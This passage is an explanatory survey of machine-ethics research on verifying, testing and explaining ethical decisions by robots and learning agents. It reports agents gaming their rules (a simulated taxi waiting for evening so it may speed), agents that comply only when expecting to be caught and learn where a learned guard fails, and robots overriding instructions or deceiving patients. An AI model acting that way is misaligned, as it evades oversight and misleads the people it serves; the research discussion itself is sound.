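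A theorem prover can then try to derive these requirements from a formal description of the agent. It uses logical deduction instead of searching through states, so it can handle agents with too many states for a model checker. But a failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the agent may break the rules or the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists.

In Mermet and Simon's main example, agent C rejects a meeting date agent A proposed and must give A and B a reason. C prefers lying to hurting someone's feelings, but otherwise tells the truth. If C is ill, it must tell A so. If the real reason is a date with A's wife, C must instead tell A that it is ill or that it had an accident in a car B had lent it.

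The same requirements apply to what C tells B. In the example, news of the date would hurt A but not B, so an agent in C's position that provably follows these rules would lie to A about the date and tell B the truth.

### What a car ought to do

Temporal logic is awkward for expressing obligations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) explain in *Algorithmic Ethics* that the operator □ ("always") cannot stand for "ought", because whatever is always true is true now. If □ meant "ought", a car that ought to change lanes would necessarily do so, but real agents sometimes fail to do what they should. Such a failure would create a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows, so the logic could not determine what the car ought to do next.

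One approach uses a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, in which each possible future has a value. One action dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever everyone else does, and better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and an agent ought to bring about whatever all of its optimal actions guarantee.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used this logic to express part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars. They found that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident. They also built the first model checker for the logic and used it to work out which obligations a highway-driving controller has.

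The logic has its own weakness, because it compares actions without using probabilities. Suppose braking is worth 5 whether or not another car cuts in, while keeping speed is worth 8 if no car cuts in and −100 if one does. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and the car has no obligation to brake, even if the other car is almost certain to cut in.

### Governors and learned behaviour

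Many agents learn what to do instead of following plans that a programmer wrote. One way to get a guarantee about such an agent is to have an ethical governor check its actions. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit Arkin's group with the first ethical governor. This governor intercepted commands to use lethal force, gathered evidence about the situation and vetoed any command that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. A later version monitored conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers and could intervene when it detected signs of trouble such as raised voices.

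A governor that can only veto actions is little use when harm comes from inaction, so the Asimov robot's planner can propose rescues of its own.

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues introduced a normative supervisor that applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which exceptions can override general rules. A theorem prover then determines which actions comply with the norms.

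*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) used the supervisor during training. The agent received a punishment whenever the prover concluded that an action violated a norm. It learned to balance avoiding violations against pursuing its ordinary goal, and the method worked whatever the size of the punishment. This removes some guesswork, since designers usually have to decide by hand which actions to punish and how severely.

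The prover shows only that a particular action breaks a norm in a particular situation, not that the trained agent will avoid such actions. To guarantee that, the supervisor has to keep checking the agent's actions after training and block any that break a norm.

*Norms at a Price* (2026) gives a further reason to keep the governor outside the learned agent. Training can teach an agent to comply only when it expects to be caught violating a rule. If a governor makes the forbidden action unavailable, it no longer matters whether the agent expects to be caught. The paper argues that a learned guard, such as a language model that judges each action, reintroduces the problem because a capable agent can learn where the guard fails.

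This argument is convincing for actions that a simple rule can identify. A governor can stop a care robot from unlocking the medicine cabinet without a nurse's code, no matter what the robot has learned. The argument is much harder to apply to an agent that sends emails. Whether an email breaches a patient's confidentiality depends on its meaning, so a rule-based governor would probably need a language model to classify the email. If the language model made a mistake, the governor could let through an email that breaches confidentiality, even if its own logic had no errors.

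Researchers can also try to verify the learned agent itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes between checking a single decision and checking a whole course of action. For a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, checking a single decision means trying to show that the neural network won't choose "forward" for any sensor reading that noise could plausibly produce.

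A verifier can check in two ways whether a neural network would choose a wrong action for any input reading in a given range. It can search for a reading that produces the wrong action, but in the worst case the time required grows exponentially with the size of the network. Or it can calculate limits on what the network could output across the whole range. If these limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the range into smaller parts and tries again. Some newer methods, including one that Marzari and colleagues published in 2025, give a weaker result, which is only a bound on the probability of an unsafe action.

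Checking a whole course of action is harder, since small errors can build up even if each individual decision passes. The verifier also needs an accurate model of how the world responds to each action, or at least a cautious approximation. Runtime shields, which reject unsafe actions much as a governor does, can guarantee safety over time. However, Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated them mainly in small, simple environments.

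### What the proofs assume

Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but they say that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". However, the proof shows only that the robot's choice follows from its rules and beliefs, so the reasons are right only if the rules and beliefs are right.

The most obvious assumption is that the agent perceives its surroundings accurately. Arkin's group stated that its governor depended on a weapon being able to tell targets apart in the confusion of war, and its case studies supplied this information in advance. The Asimov robot didn't have to recognise danger itself either. Four cameras tracked markers on the robots and objects, and the researchers had specified which object was dangerous.

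If a proof guarantees that an agent chooses correctly whenever all its relevant beliefs are true, the chance of a wrong choice is at most the sum of each belief's chance of being false. An agent that relies on five beliefs, each false 1% of the time, could still choose wrongly in up to 5% of cases.

The proofs also depend on predictions. The Asimov robot assumed that the human would walk in a straight line to an object, but a real person might turn round halfway. The aircraft relied on its planner to find the options and label them correctly. If the planner overlooked an empty field, the aircraft could land on a road and still satisfy every property the researchers proved.

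Finally, the model has to resemble the world. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), a robot on a grid of 25 squares tried to stop two people from falling into a hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its destination, but not that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. The researchers could prove only that if the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person did not fall.

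The grid had replaced an earlier experiment with small physical robots. In that experiment, when two "humans" headed for the hole, the robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Bremner and colleagues report that probabilities calculated from the grid were very different from the experimental results.

Engineers can monitor some of these assumptions after deployment. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write the assumptions down once, then use them both to limit the model checker's search and to generate a monitor for the working robot. If the monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, the proof no longer applies, and a care robot could call the nurse. But the monitor can check only what the robot senses. If a patient hides a tablet under her tongue and the robot records that she has swallowed it, the monitor may miss the error.

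## Why an agent can follow its rules and still act wrongly

A hidden tablet misleads the care robot by giving it a false belief. But an agent can also act wrongly when all its beliefs are true and it breaks none of its rules. The rules may combine to forbid something their authors wanted, or the agent may find a way to make an inconvenient rule stop applying. In other cases, a decent person would break the rule.

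### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that can turn on its lights and try to evacuate the people inside. When a fire breaks out at night, it should do both, since people cannot find their way out in the dark, but the home's program does not allow it to take both actions.

The program applied the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and concerns actions with both good and bad effects. In the version that Dennis and Fisher used, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

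1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good outweighs the bad overall.

"Good" and "bad" here mean having a positive or negative utility, a number for how desirable something is. The published model, which is simplified, lists only two utilities. The lights being on scores −1 because they use electricity, and people being safe scores +10. The model also contains a few statements about causes:

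- People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime.
- People leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

One thing counts as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Without the lights, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. The lights being on is therefore a bad consequence that is a means to a good one, which condition 4 forbids regardless of the size of the net gain, which here is 9.

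Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4, but the published numbers also fail two others, if everything without a listed utility counts as 0.

| Condition | Turning on the lights and evacuating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both actions score 0 | Met |
| 2 | The home intends the lights to be on, which scores −1 | Not met |
| 3 | The intended consequences are the lights being on (−1) and people leaving (0) | Not met |
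| 4 | The lights being on (−1) is a means to safety (+10) | Not met |
| 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Met |

The alternatives fail too, because condition 5 requires a total above 0. Attempting an evacuation in the dark gets nobody out and scores 0, turning on the lights alone scores −1, and doing nothing scores 0, so the program has no permissible option.

Dennis and Fisher are inclined to repair the model by treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on. The −1 then applies to the electricity use, which helps nobody escape, so condition 4 is satisfied. Condition 2 is also satisfied, at least as the paper words it, but the accompanying formula is stricter and would still rule the action out. Condition 3 fails until someone lists people's safety among the intended consequences.

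This repair changes how effects are counted, but not what happens in the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* suggests a more principled repair. Later versions of the principle distinguish between causing a morally grave harm, such as a death, as a side effect and causing it as a means. Using some electricity is not a grave harm, but the program treats −1 and −1,000 alike. A threshold would fix that, though someone would have to decide where grave harm begins.

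### What sign-off misses

Supporters of explicit rules often point out that the people affected can read an agent's values and priorities and approve them. But a system built from approved values still needs further checking, as the smart home shows. A resident would probably accept every line of the model, since electricity costs a little, safety matters far more, and people need light to get out. The fault appears only when the lines are combined, and the developers themselves missed it and could not at first agree on how to fix it.

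People can judge conduct more easily than formulas. Almost any resident could say that the home should evacuate whenever there is a fire. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that it would do so in all circumstances, by day and by night. Checking both times matters because the home does not need the lights in daylight, so condition 4 causes no trouble then. Once someone had repaired condition 3, a fire drill at noon would go perfectly without revealing the problem with condition 4.

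Sign-off can also go out of date if the home learns its users' preferences. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise a warning when the preferences it has learned conflict with ordinary ethics. This would catch a home that had learned to put saving electricity above everything else, if the scenarios included a night-time fire.

### Norm avoidance

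An agent can use the wording of its rules to do what its developers didn't want. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. The agent avoids breaking a norm by changing the situation so that the norm no longer applies. Some people did this during Covid-19 lockdowns by adopting dogs, partly because dog owners could go out for walks.

Alcaraz noticed the problem in a simulated taxi trained by reinforcement learning. The taxi was not supposed to speed unless it was running late, which the program defined as carrying a passenger in the evening. In one version of the simulation, the taxi lost 1 point for each step it drove with a passenger at normal speed, half a point for each step at high speed, and nothing while it had no passenger. It would therefore lose 10 points on a ten-step journey during the day but only 5 in the evening. The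 taxi learned to wait for evening before collecting its passenger, and then drove fast.

The training method made this almost inevitable. The taxi first looked for the behaviours with the fewest violations, then chose the one that earned the most reward. Driving slowly by day and driving fast in the evening both involved no violations, so the taxi chose between them by reward. It finished training with no violations and the highest possible reward, and someone who looked only at those two figures would have thought it perfect.

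Alcaraz separates norm avoidance from legitimate use of an exception by asking who triggered the exception and why. An agent is responsible for triggering an exception if another available action would have made it less likely to apply. Using the exception is acceptable if something else triggered it and the agent cannot reach its goal while complying with the norm. It is also acceptable if the agent triggered it while pursuing another legitimate goal that it could not have reached otherwise. The formal definition appears to require both justifications at once, but either one is enough in the test cases.

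The proposed remedy changes what the agent ranks above reward. The simplest version, Lex, first minimises violations, then the use of exceptions that the agent triggered itself. Lex-C also prefers a fully compliant route to the goal when one exists, even if the agent did not trigger the exception. Lex-O also excuses an agent that was pursuing another legitimate goal. Alcaraz compared all three with an agent that only maximised reward.

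| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| An obstacle blocks the road but there is a detour | Take the detour | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| An energy system may buy from the national grid only if it is short, so it could run itself short on purpose | Use the normal amount and don't buy | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
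| The same system is short because it shared energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| A tram may speed only if it is late, so it could wait for more passengers and then speed | Leave on time | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| The tram waits at a busy stop to serve more people | Wait, then shorten the next stop | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

These are tiny examples written to illustrate the definition, so a perfect score mainly shows that Lex-O implements it correctly. The fourth case is also debatable, and Alcaraz recommends Lex-C to anyone who thinks the energy system should not profit from its generosity. Lex-O relies on a programmer's list of legitimate goals, and a longer list gives the agent more ways to justify its actions.

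The remedy also doesn't cover two agents that trigger exceptions for each other, since neither is responsible for the exception that applies to it. Alcaraz acknowledges this gap and says that no existing method can guarantee that an agent won't avoid norms.

### When breaking the rule is right

Removing every exception would stop an agent from exploiting them, but rigid rules sometimes require the wrong action, as when a car can avoid an accident only by crossing a double white line. *Immune Moral Models?* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021) argues that programmers cannot write an exception for every such case in advance. It proposes that agents should be capable of pro-social rule breaking, or deliberately breaking a rule to benefit others.

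Researchers surveyed 156 people to learn when they would approve of a volunteer at a vaccination centre during the Covid-19 pandemic taking doses from people whose turn had come and giving them to celebrities, who would persuade sceptics to get vaccinated. On average, participants would postpone up to 50% of the people due a dose if those people were at low risk, and up to 22% if they were at high risk.

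The survey does not establish either of the conclusions that Ramanayake and colleagues draw from it: that people do not simply maximise total benefit, and that an agent should never break a rule if this would seriously harm someone. A person who simply added up benefits and harms would also postpone fewer people as the risk to them rose. Participants also could not refuse to postpone anyone, because they had to give a number between 1 and 100.

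In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur built a simulated robot that can bend its rules. It follows an elderly resident around the house and records daily activities, but the resident tells it not to come into the bathroom. Bathroom visits usually last about ten minutes, but in one run the resident never came out. A robot that always obeyed its rules stayed outside indefinitely, and one that added up utilities went in after more than two hours. The rule-bending robot went in after about 15 minutes.

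In another run, the resident was fine and took 20 minutes. The rule-bending robot again went in after 15 minutes, this time intruding unnecessarily. Ramanayake and Nallur count the intrusion against the robot, but it had the same evidence at that point in both runs, so its choice was equally reasonable in both.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the rule-following robot, because the researchers deliberately gave it an incomplete set of rules. The simulation may also have left out the best response. The robot could stay outside, go in or recharge, but it could not knock and ask whether the resident was all right.

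Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, used the same approach in a robot that gives medicine reminders. One of its rules is to alert a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the dose. The robot can break a rule only if two checks succeed:

- **Expert opinion.** The robot looks up the three most similar cases in a database of verdicts from an experienced care practitioner, and these must on balance support the action.
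- **Character.** The action must fit the robot's settings for autonomy, wellbeing and risk. If the expert supports breaking a rule for the sake of wellbeing, for example, the action's autonomy score must not fall below (*C* − 10)/10, where *C* is the robot's autonomy setting. A setting of 9 allows nothing below −0.1, while a setting of 3 allows scores down to −0.7.

All four robot characters that the researchers tried alerted the care worker promptly when the medicine was vital, such as insulin, because the expert agreed with the rule. They differed over a mild painkiller. One robot that favoured autonomy gave two more reminders and then only recorded the missed dose. For a more cautious robot, that was too risky, so it kept reminding the resident, which showed little respect for the resident's autonomy.

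Two ethicists rated the four robots in six cases on a scale from 1 to 5, and only one of the 48 ratings was below 3. But the researchers had asked them to take each robot's character into account, so the ratings partly measure whether a robot acted in keeping with its character, which it can do while acting badly. For example, one ethicist gave two of the robots a 3 for promptly reporting a resident who kept missing a moderately important medicine, reasoning that robots that valued autonomy so highly should have overridden the expert. The database has a similar weakness, because the robot will repeat any mistake its one expert made.

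### From a principle to a rule that a computer can check

Another approach is to write the exceptions into the rules and check them before anyone uses the robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for doing this, known as SLEEC after the five kinds of norm in the title. Its example is a home robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help if they fall.

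The developers first list what the robot can sense and do. Ethicists, lawyers, users and others then choose the principles that matter and find something the robot can detect that stands in for each one. For respect for autonomy, this might be whether the person agrees to a call for help, which the robot can find out through speech recognition. The group then writes rules in a simple formal language. With the names shortened, the rule about falls is:

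```
when OnFloor then CallHelp within 4 minutes
unless (not agrees) then not CallHelp within 4 minutes
```

If the robot finds the person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. But if the person does not agree to the call, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

Next, software checks the rules for conflicts. Another rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the person refuses help and the alarm sounds a minute later. The robot then has to call by the third minute, but the ban on calling lasts until the fourth, so it cannot obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but the rule then protects a conscious person's refusal for only a minute, even when there is no fire. Lifting the ban early only when the smoke alarm sounds would avoid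 this. The software can find a conflict, but people still have to choose a good way to resolve it.

A second tool checks the whole set of rules together for harmful behaviour that they fail to prevent and necessary behaviour that they make impossible. In this case it found that a robot that followed the rule perfectly would leave an unconscious person on the floor without calling for help, because the person cannot consent. The revised rule imposes the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise a reply.

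This tool would probably have found the smart home's fault too, if someone had specified that evacuation at night must remain possible. It cannot find problems that depend on needs nobody has specified.

The developers then build the rules into the robot's training and into guardrails that block forbidden actions. They also check a model of the design against the rules. In the example, engineers had mistakenly made the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker produced a counterexample in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and calls for help after five, one minute too late. If the developers cannot fix a problem like this, Calinescu and colleagues want them to cancel the robot and would regard that as a success for the process.

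Such checks are valuable because a corrected mistake can easily return. Calinescu and colleagues say that the guardrail for the revised rule blocks the call unless the person agrees or a more urgent rule applies. They do not mention whether the person is responsive, so an agent programmed from that description would again abandon the unconscious person.

The checks do not prevent norm avoidance, and every "unless" in a rule is an opportunity for it. A robot rewarded for finishing its cooking tasks might learn to ask people on the floor, "You don't need anyone, do you?" More of them would say no, and the robot would still be following every rule.

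### Testing with scenarios

Scenario tests check what an agent does in particular situations. In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) found no evidence that commercial care robots could reason about ethics, and offered manufacturers a shared set of scenarios for improving them. A fixed set helps people compare robots, but developers can tune a robot to pass it.

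In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose a program that searches for situations likely to expose bad decisions or bring ethical principles into conflict, and runs the agent in them. Another program passes or fails each result according to an ethical model. Stakeholders then review a selection of passes and failures, and the system adjusts the model when they disagree with a verdict. The process ends when they accept the verdicts, even if the agent is still failing tests.

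Showing stakeholders specific cases can reveal problems they would miss when signing off on a list of values. A resident who saw that the smart home had passed a test by leaving everyone in a dark, burning house would object immediately. But stakeholders can only correct the cases they see. They may also disagree, so Akintunde and colleagues let each group develop its own model and use the resulting cases in negotiations.

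The main example is a self-driving car with an ambulance behind it. Failing to give way scores −1, damaging another car scores −0.5, and hitting a person scores −2. The car passes if its action scores within a chosen margin, ε, of the best one available. It should pass if it blocks the ambulance because the only alternative is to hit a pedestrian, and fail if it blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another car. In the second case, its action scores 0.5 below the best option, so the car wrongly passes if the tester sets ε to 0.5 or more.

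In this version of the test, only the agent's last action counts. Alcaraz's taxi would pass, because by the time it drives fast it is evening and the exception applies. Another version scores the whole sequence of actions by its consequences, which would include the hours the taxi spent waiting. The taxi would fail that version only if someone had assigned a penalty to the passenger's wait, which the designer of the simulation had not done.

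## Explaining an action and justifying it

A developer can learn what went wrong from a failed test or a model checker's counterexample, but neither would mean much to a patient who wants to know why the robot told the nurse. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that verified ethical behaviour is not enough to justify trust, and that an agent must also be able to explain its decisions. Dennis and Fisher point out that people tolerate a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained breach of their privacy.

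### One without the other

An explanation is an account of what led the agent to act as it did, and a justification is an account of the reasons that made the action right or permissible. An action can have either without the other.

Suppose a visitor asks a care robot how a patient is, and it replies that she refused her heart medicine this morning. The true explanation is that the robot has a plan for answering visitors' questions, and the refusal was the latest entry in its log. An engineer can use this explanation to find what to fix, but it does not justify the reply, because the patient had not agreed to share the information and telling the visitor did nothing to protect her.

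The robot that left a patient alone because its battery was low is the reverse case. Leaving her alone was justified, since she was competent to decide and missing the dose would do her little harm. But those facts did not influence the robot. If it cited them when she asked why it had left, its explanation would be false, even though the facts were true and the action was permissible.

### Why this and not that

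People who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind, and an explanation that addresses that alternative is called a contrastive explanation. A patient who asks an agent "Why did you tell the nurse?" may mean "instead of reminding me again" or "instead of telling my daughter". The risk of harm explains why the agent didn't just remind the patient again, but the daughter could also have fetched help. The agent told the nurse instead of her because the patient's treatment is confidential.

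GenEth, the Andersons' program that learns principles from ethicists, is well suited to explaining and justifying actions because it always compares two options. It scores both on each ethical feature, such as harm or autonomy, and subtracts one score from the other. The principle it has learned then determines from these differences which option to prefer. According to Dennis and Fisher, the program can report how the options compared and cite the principle to justify its choice.

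Suppose telling the nurse scores one point lower on respect for autonomy than reminding the patient again, but two points higher on preventing harm. The robot could say that telling the nurse respected the patient's wishes less but protected her more, and that its principle favours protection when the scores differ by this much. This answer is better than "I wanted to keep you safe", which leaves out the loss to her autonomy.

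### From a principle to the reasons for a verdict

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, generate reasons from a formal model of what a robot can do. The model lists the robot's possible actions and their effects, the facts at the start, and the goal. Each action and fact has a utility, and those with a negative utility count as bad. An ethical principle is a formula that a plan either satisfies or fails. The researchers use three:

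- Deontology permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself.
- The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if it causes no bad fact that holds at the end.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if its final state is at least as good as any other the robot could reach.

Suppose a patient refuses a tablet, and her care robot considers hiding it in her yoghurt and then recording that she took it willingly. Both actions are bad in themselves. At the end, she has had her dose (+5) but has a false belief about what she ate (−3), and everything else scores 0. The only alternative is to accept her refusal, which scores 0 overall.

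| Principle | Verdict on hiding the tablet | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Impermissible | Hiding the tablet is bad, and so is making a false record |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | The false belief is bad, and the robot caused it |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than 0 |

To find these reasons, the program looks for the smallest sets of true statements that guarantee the verdict, called sufficient reasons. Under deontology there are two here, Bad(hide) and Bad(record), because either alone would rule out the plan. Neither is necessary, since the plan would still fail without it. The plan would be permissible only if both were removed, so the program combines them into the set {Bad(hide), Bad(record)}, called the necessary reason.

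The do-no-harm principle's formula, Bad(false belief) → ¬Caused(false belief), fails only if the false belief is bad and the robot caused it. Together, these two statements form the one sufficient reason, and each is necessary. In a simpler example from *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), the badness of lying is both sufficient and necessary for the verdict.

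These distinctions matter to anyone who wants to change the outcome. An engineer who learned only that hiding tablets was bad might stop the robot from hiding them but leave it making false records. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives a similar example about university admissions. One sufficient reason for rejecting an applicant is that she failed both the essay and the interview. Another is that she failed the interview, had medium grades and scored below 1450 on the SAT, an American entrance exam. A better essay would not have changed the decision, because the second reason would still have applied.

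The account also depends on what counts as a cause. Krarup and colleagues say a robot causes a fact if one of its actions has that effect and the fact holds at the end. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) uses a but-for test, as the smart home's program did. Suppose the robot and a nurse both switch off a patient's call bell. Under the but-for test, neither is a cause, because the other would have switched the bell off anyway. A robot using this test could truthfully tell a patient who had rung for help that it was not a cause, but that would be a poor answer.

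To answer a contrastive question, the program adds the user's alternative and chosen ethical principle to the planning problem. If no plan satisfies both, it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes the alternative, and reports why that plan is impermissible. For example, a nurse could ask why the robot accepted the patient's refusal instead of hiding the tablet. Under the do-no-harm principle, the program would answer that hiding it would have given the patient a false belief. She could then ask again under utilitarianism and learn that the deception is permissible.

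Changing principles in this way can mislead the person asking. In the paper's trolley example, a railway worker first asks about the do-no-harm principle and then about utilitarianism. The second answer is that doing nothing is permissible under the do-no-harm principle and that pulling the lever is permissible under utilitarianism. It leaves out that utilitarianism forbids doing nothing, so he could easily conclude that either choice was acceptable.

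### Reasons found afterwards

This method requires a model of the agent's options, but not knowledge of how the agent chose among them. In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) treat this as an advantage. They propose a separate governor that would search an ethical and legal code for reasons to justify whatever an opaque system had decided or was about to do. They argue that people often act on intuition and find their reasons later, and that society can ignore the original motive if the action and the reasons meet its standards. They would even let a second neural network produce the reasons, as long as the reasons consistently complied with the code.

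A justification found after the action is enough for some purposes. For example, people can judge whether a neural network's reply to a visitor breached a patient's confidentiality without understanding the network. But such a justification is little help in predicting what the system will do next, and it does not establish whether the stated reason influenced the choice.

A search for reasons can also find one for a bad action. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want the code to accommodate several ethical traditions, because reasonable people disagree. If the governor approved any action with at least one acceptable reason, the robot could hide the tablet on utilitarian grounds. If each of three principles wrongly permits 20% of bad actions, and these errors are independent, at least one principle permits 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 49% of bad actions. The code therefore also has to specify which reasons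 override others.

### Asking a robot about its rules

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, built a system that answers questions about an agent's norms. In their example, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. One rule forbids it to leave with anything it has not bought:

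⟨*o*⟩ G ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*))

G means "always", and ⟨*o*⟩ makes the program count one violation for each object that breaks the rule. The other rule is to leave with everything the person wants. The rule against stealing has priority, so no number of missing items could justify a theft.

| What the robot does | Items stolen | Wanted items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses | 0 | 1 |
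| Buys the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch and steals the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot buys the glasses. When someone asks it a "why" question, the program goes through up to three steps:

1. It checks whether the question rests on a mistake. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether anything else was possible. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
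3. It constructs an alternative and compares the violations. If someone asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, it replies that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. Follow-up questions reveal that it would have had to steal the glasses.

The robot also gives a good answer when someone asks why it bought the glasses. It admits that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule. When asked a follow-up question, it says that it could have bought the watch. It had no reason to prefer the glasses and does not invent one, as a system trained to please its users might.

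The robot eventually reaches a question it cannot answer. It can state that stealing the glasses is worse than leaving the watch behind, but it cannot explain why. Kasenberg and colleagues adopt a definition of justified agency as following society's norms and explaining one's activities in terms of those norms. A robot with a bad norm could meet this standard if its society shared the norm.

The method also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. Suppose a care robot waits an hour because the risk is tiny, and the patient is harmed anyway. The robot would have to explain how a reasonable choice led to a bad result, and Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how it should do that.

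The test of the dialogues used ratings from 89 people, each of whom read five transcripts. One group read the dialogues in plain English, another read versions with untranslated rules in the robot's replies, and a third read versions with vague replies, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. People in the plain-English group were significantly more likely than those in either of the other groups to agree that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions.

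They also trusted the robot to obey norms significantly more than those who read the untranslated rules did (*p* = 0.004). The difference in trust between them and those who read the vague replies fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06), although the paper counts its prediction about trust as confirmed. The type of dialogue accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust.

### When stakeholders' norms conflict

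The shopping robot has a single set of rules, but many agents have to answer to several stakeholders. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) propose a moral adviser for such agents. Each stakeholder has an artificial representative inside the system that produces arguments based on that stakeholder's norms.

In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The system constructs five arguments:

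- **A (parents):** Parents should deal with bad behaviour, so the home should not tell the police once the parents know.
- **B (law):** A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the home should tell the police.
- **C (manufacturer):** The home should protect its customers' privacy, so it should not tell the police unless the law requires it.
- **D (teenager):** Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behaviour.
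- **E (observation):** The smoking is recreational.

Arguments A and C conflict with B. Argument D would also defeat B, but E defeats D. The program looks for sets of arguments that don't conflict with each other, that counter every attack on the set, and that can't be enlarged without breaking either condition. It finds two sets, {B, E} in favour of telling the police and {A, C, E} against it.

To choose between them, it uses a ranking of the values behind the norms, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. One set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. The set {B, E} wins because it contains legality, so the home tells the police. A single top-ranked value outweighs any number of lower ones. Liao and colleagues call this the democratic principle,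 although it involves no voting.

The system then explains that it accepts B because it rejects every argument that attacks B. But it rejects A and C because it accepts B, so this part of the explanation is circular. The ranking broke the tie. If responsibility had ranked above legality, the home would have left the matter to the parents. The parents therefore need to know what the ranking was and who chose it. Liao and colleagues recommend contrasting the winning set with the losing one, which would help. They expect certification authorities to supply rankings of values, and acknowledge that choosing a ranking may require further argument.

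The arguments are better at showing which facts mattered. If the teenager had been smoking for a medical purpose, argument D would have defeated argument B and the home would not have told the police. The teenager therefore knows which observation to challenge.

Alcaraz describes a version of Jiminy that ranks the stakeholders only as a last resort. It first checks whether the arguments already settle the matter, then combines the stakeholders' norms to see whether their joint expertise resolves it. If both steps fail, it applies a rule about whose view takes precedence in that context. This should reduce how often the home has to tell people that someone else outranks them.

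### What listeners learn from an account

Kasenberg and colleagues asked readers whether they understood the robot. Krarup and colleagues used a harder test by asking people to predict what a robot would decide next. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, excluding those who finished suspiciously quickly or slowly. Each participant read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever in the trolley problem, with a reason based on one of the three principles. About half also read its verdict on doing nothing. All participants then rated how likely the robot was to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge.

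Participants who read the utilitarian reason thought the robot significantly more likely to approve of pushing than those who read either of the other reasons. The best evidence comes from people who read only about pulling the lever. The utilitarian and deontological robots both said pulling it was permissible, so the different predictions must have come from the reasons. The do-no-harm robot condemned pulling the lever, so its verdict alone could have led people to expect it to condemn pushing too.

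Reading about both options made no significant difference. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may draw the contrast for themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information.

The participants also had to rely on their own moral views. The deontological robot had told them only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, so they had to work out for themselves that pushing a man to his death is. Most people would agree about that, but people disagree about whether a comforting lie to a patient with dementia is inherently bad, so it would be harder to predict whether the same robot would tell one.

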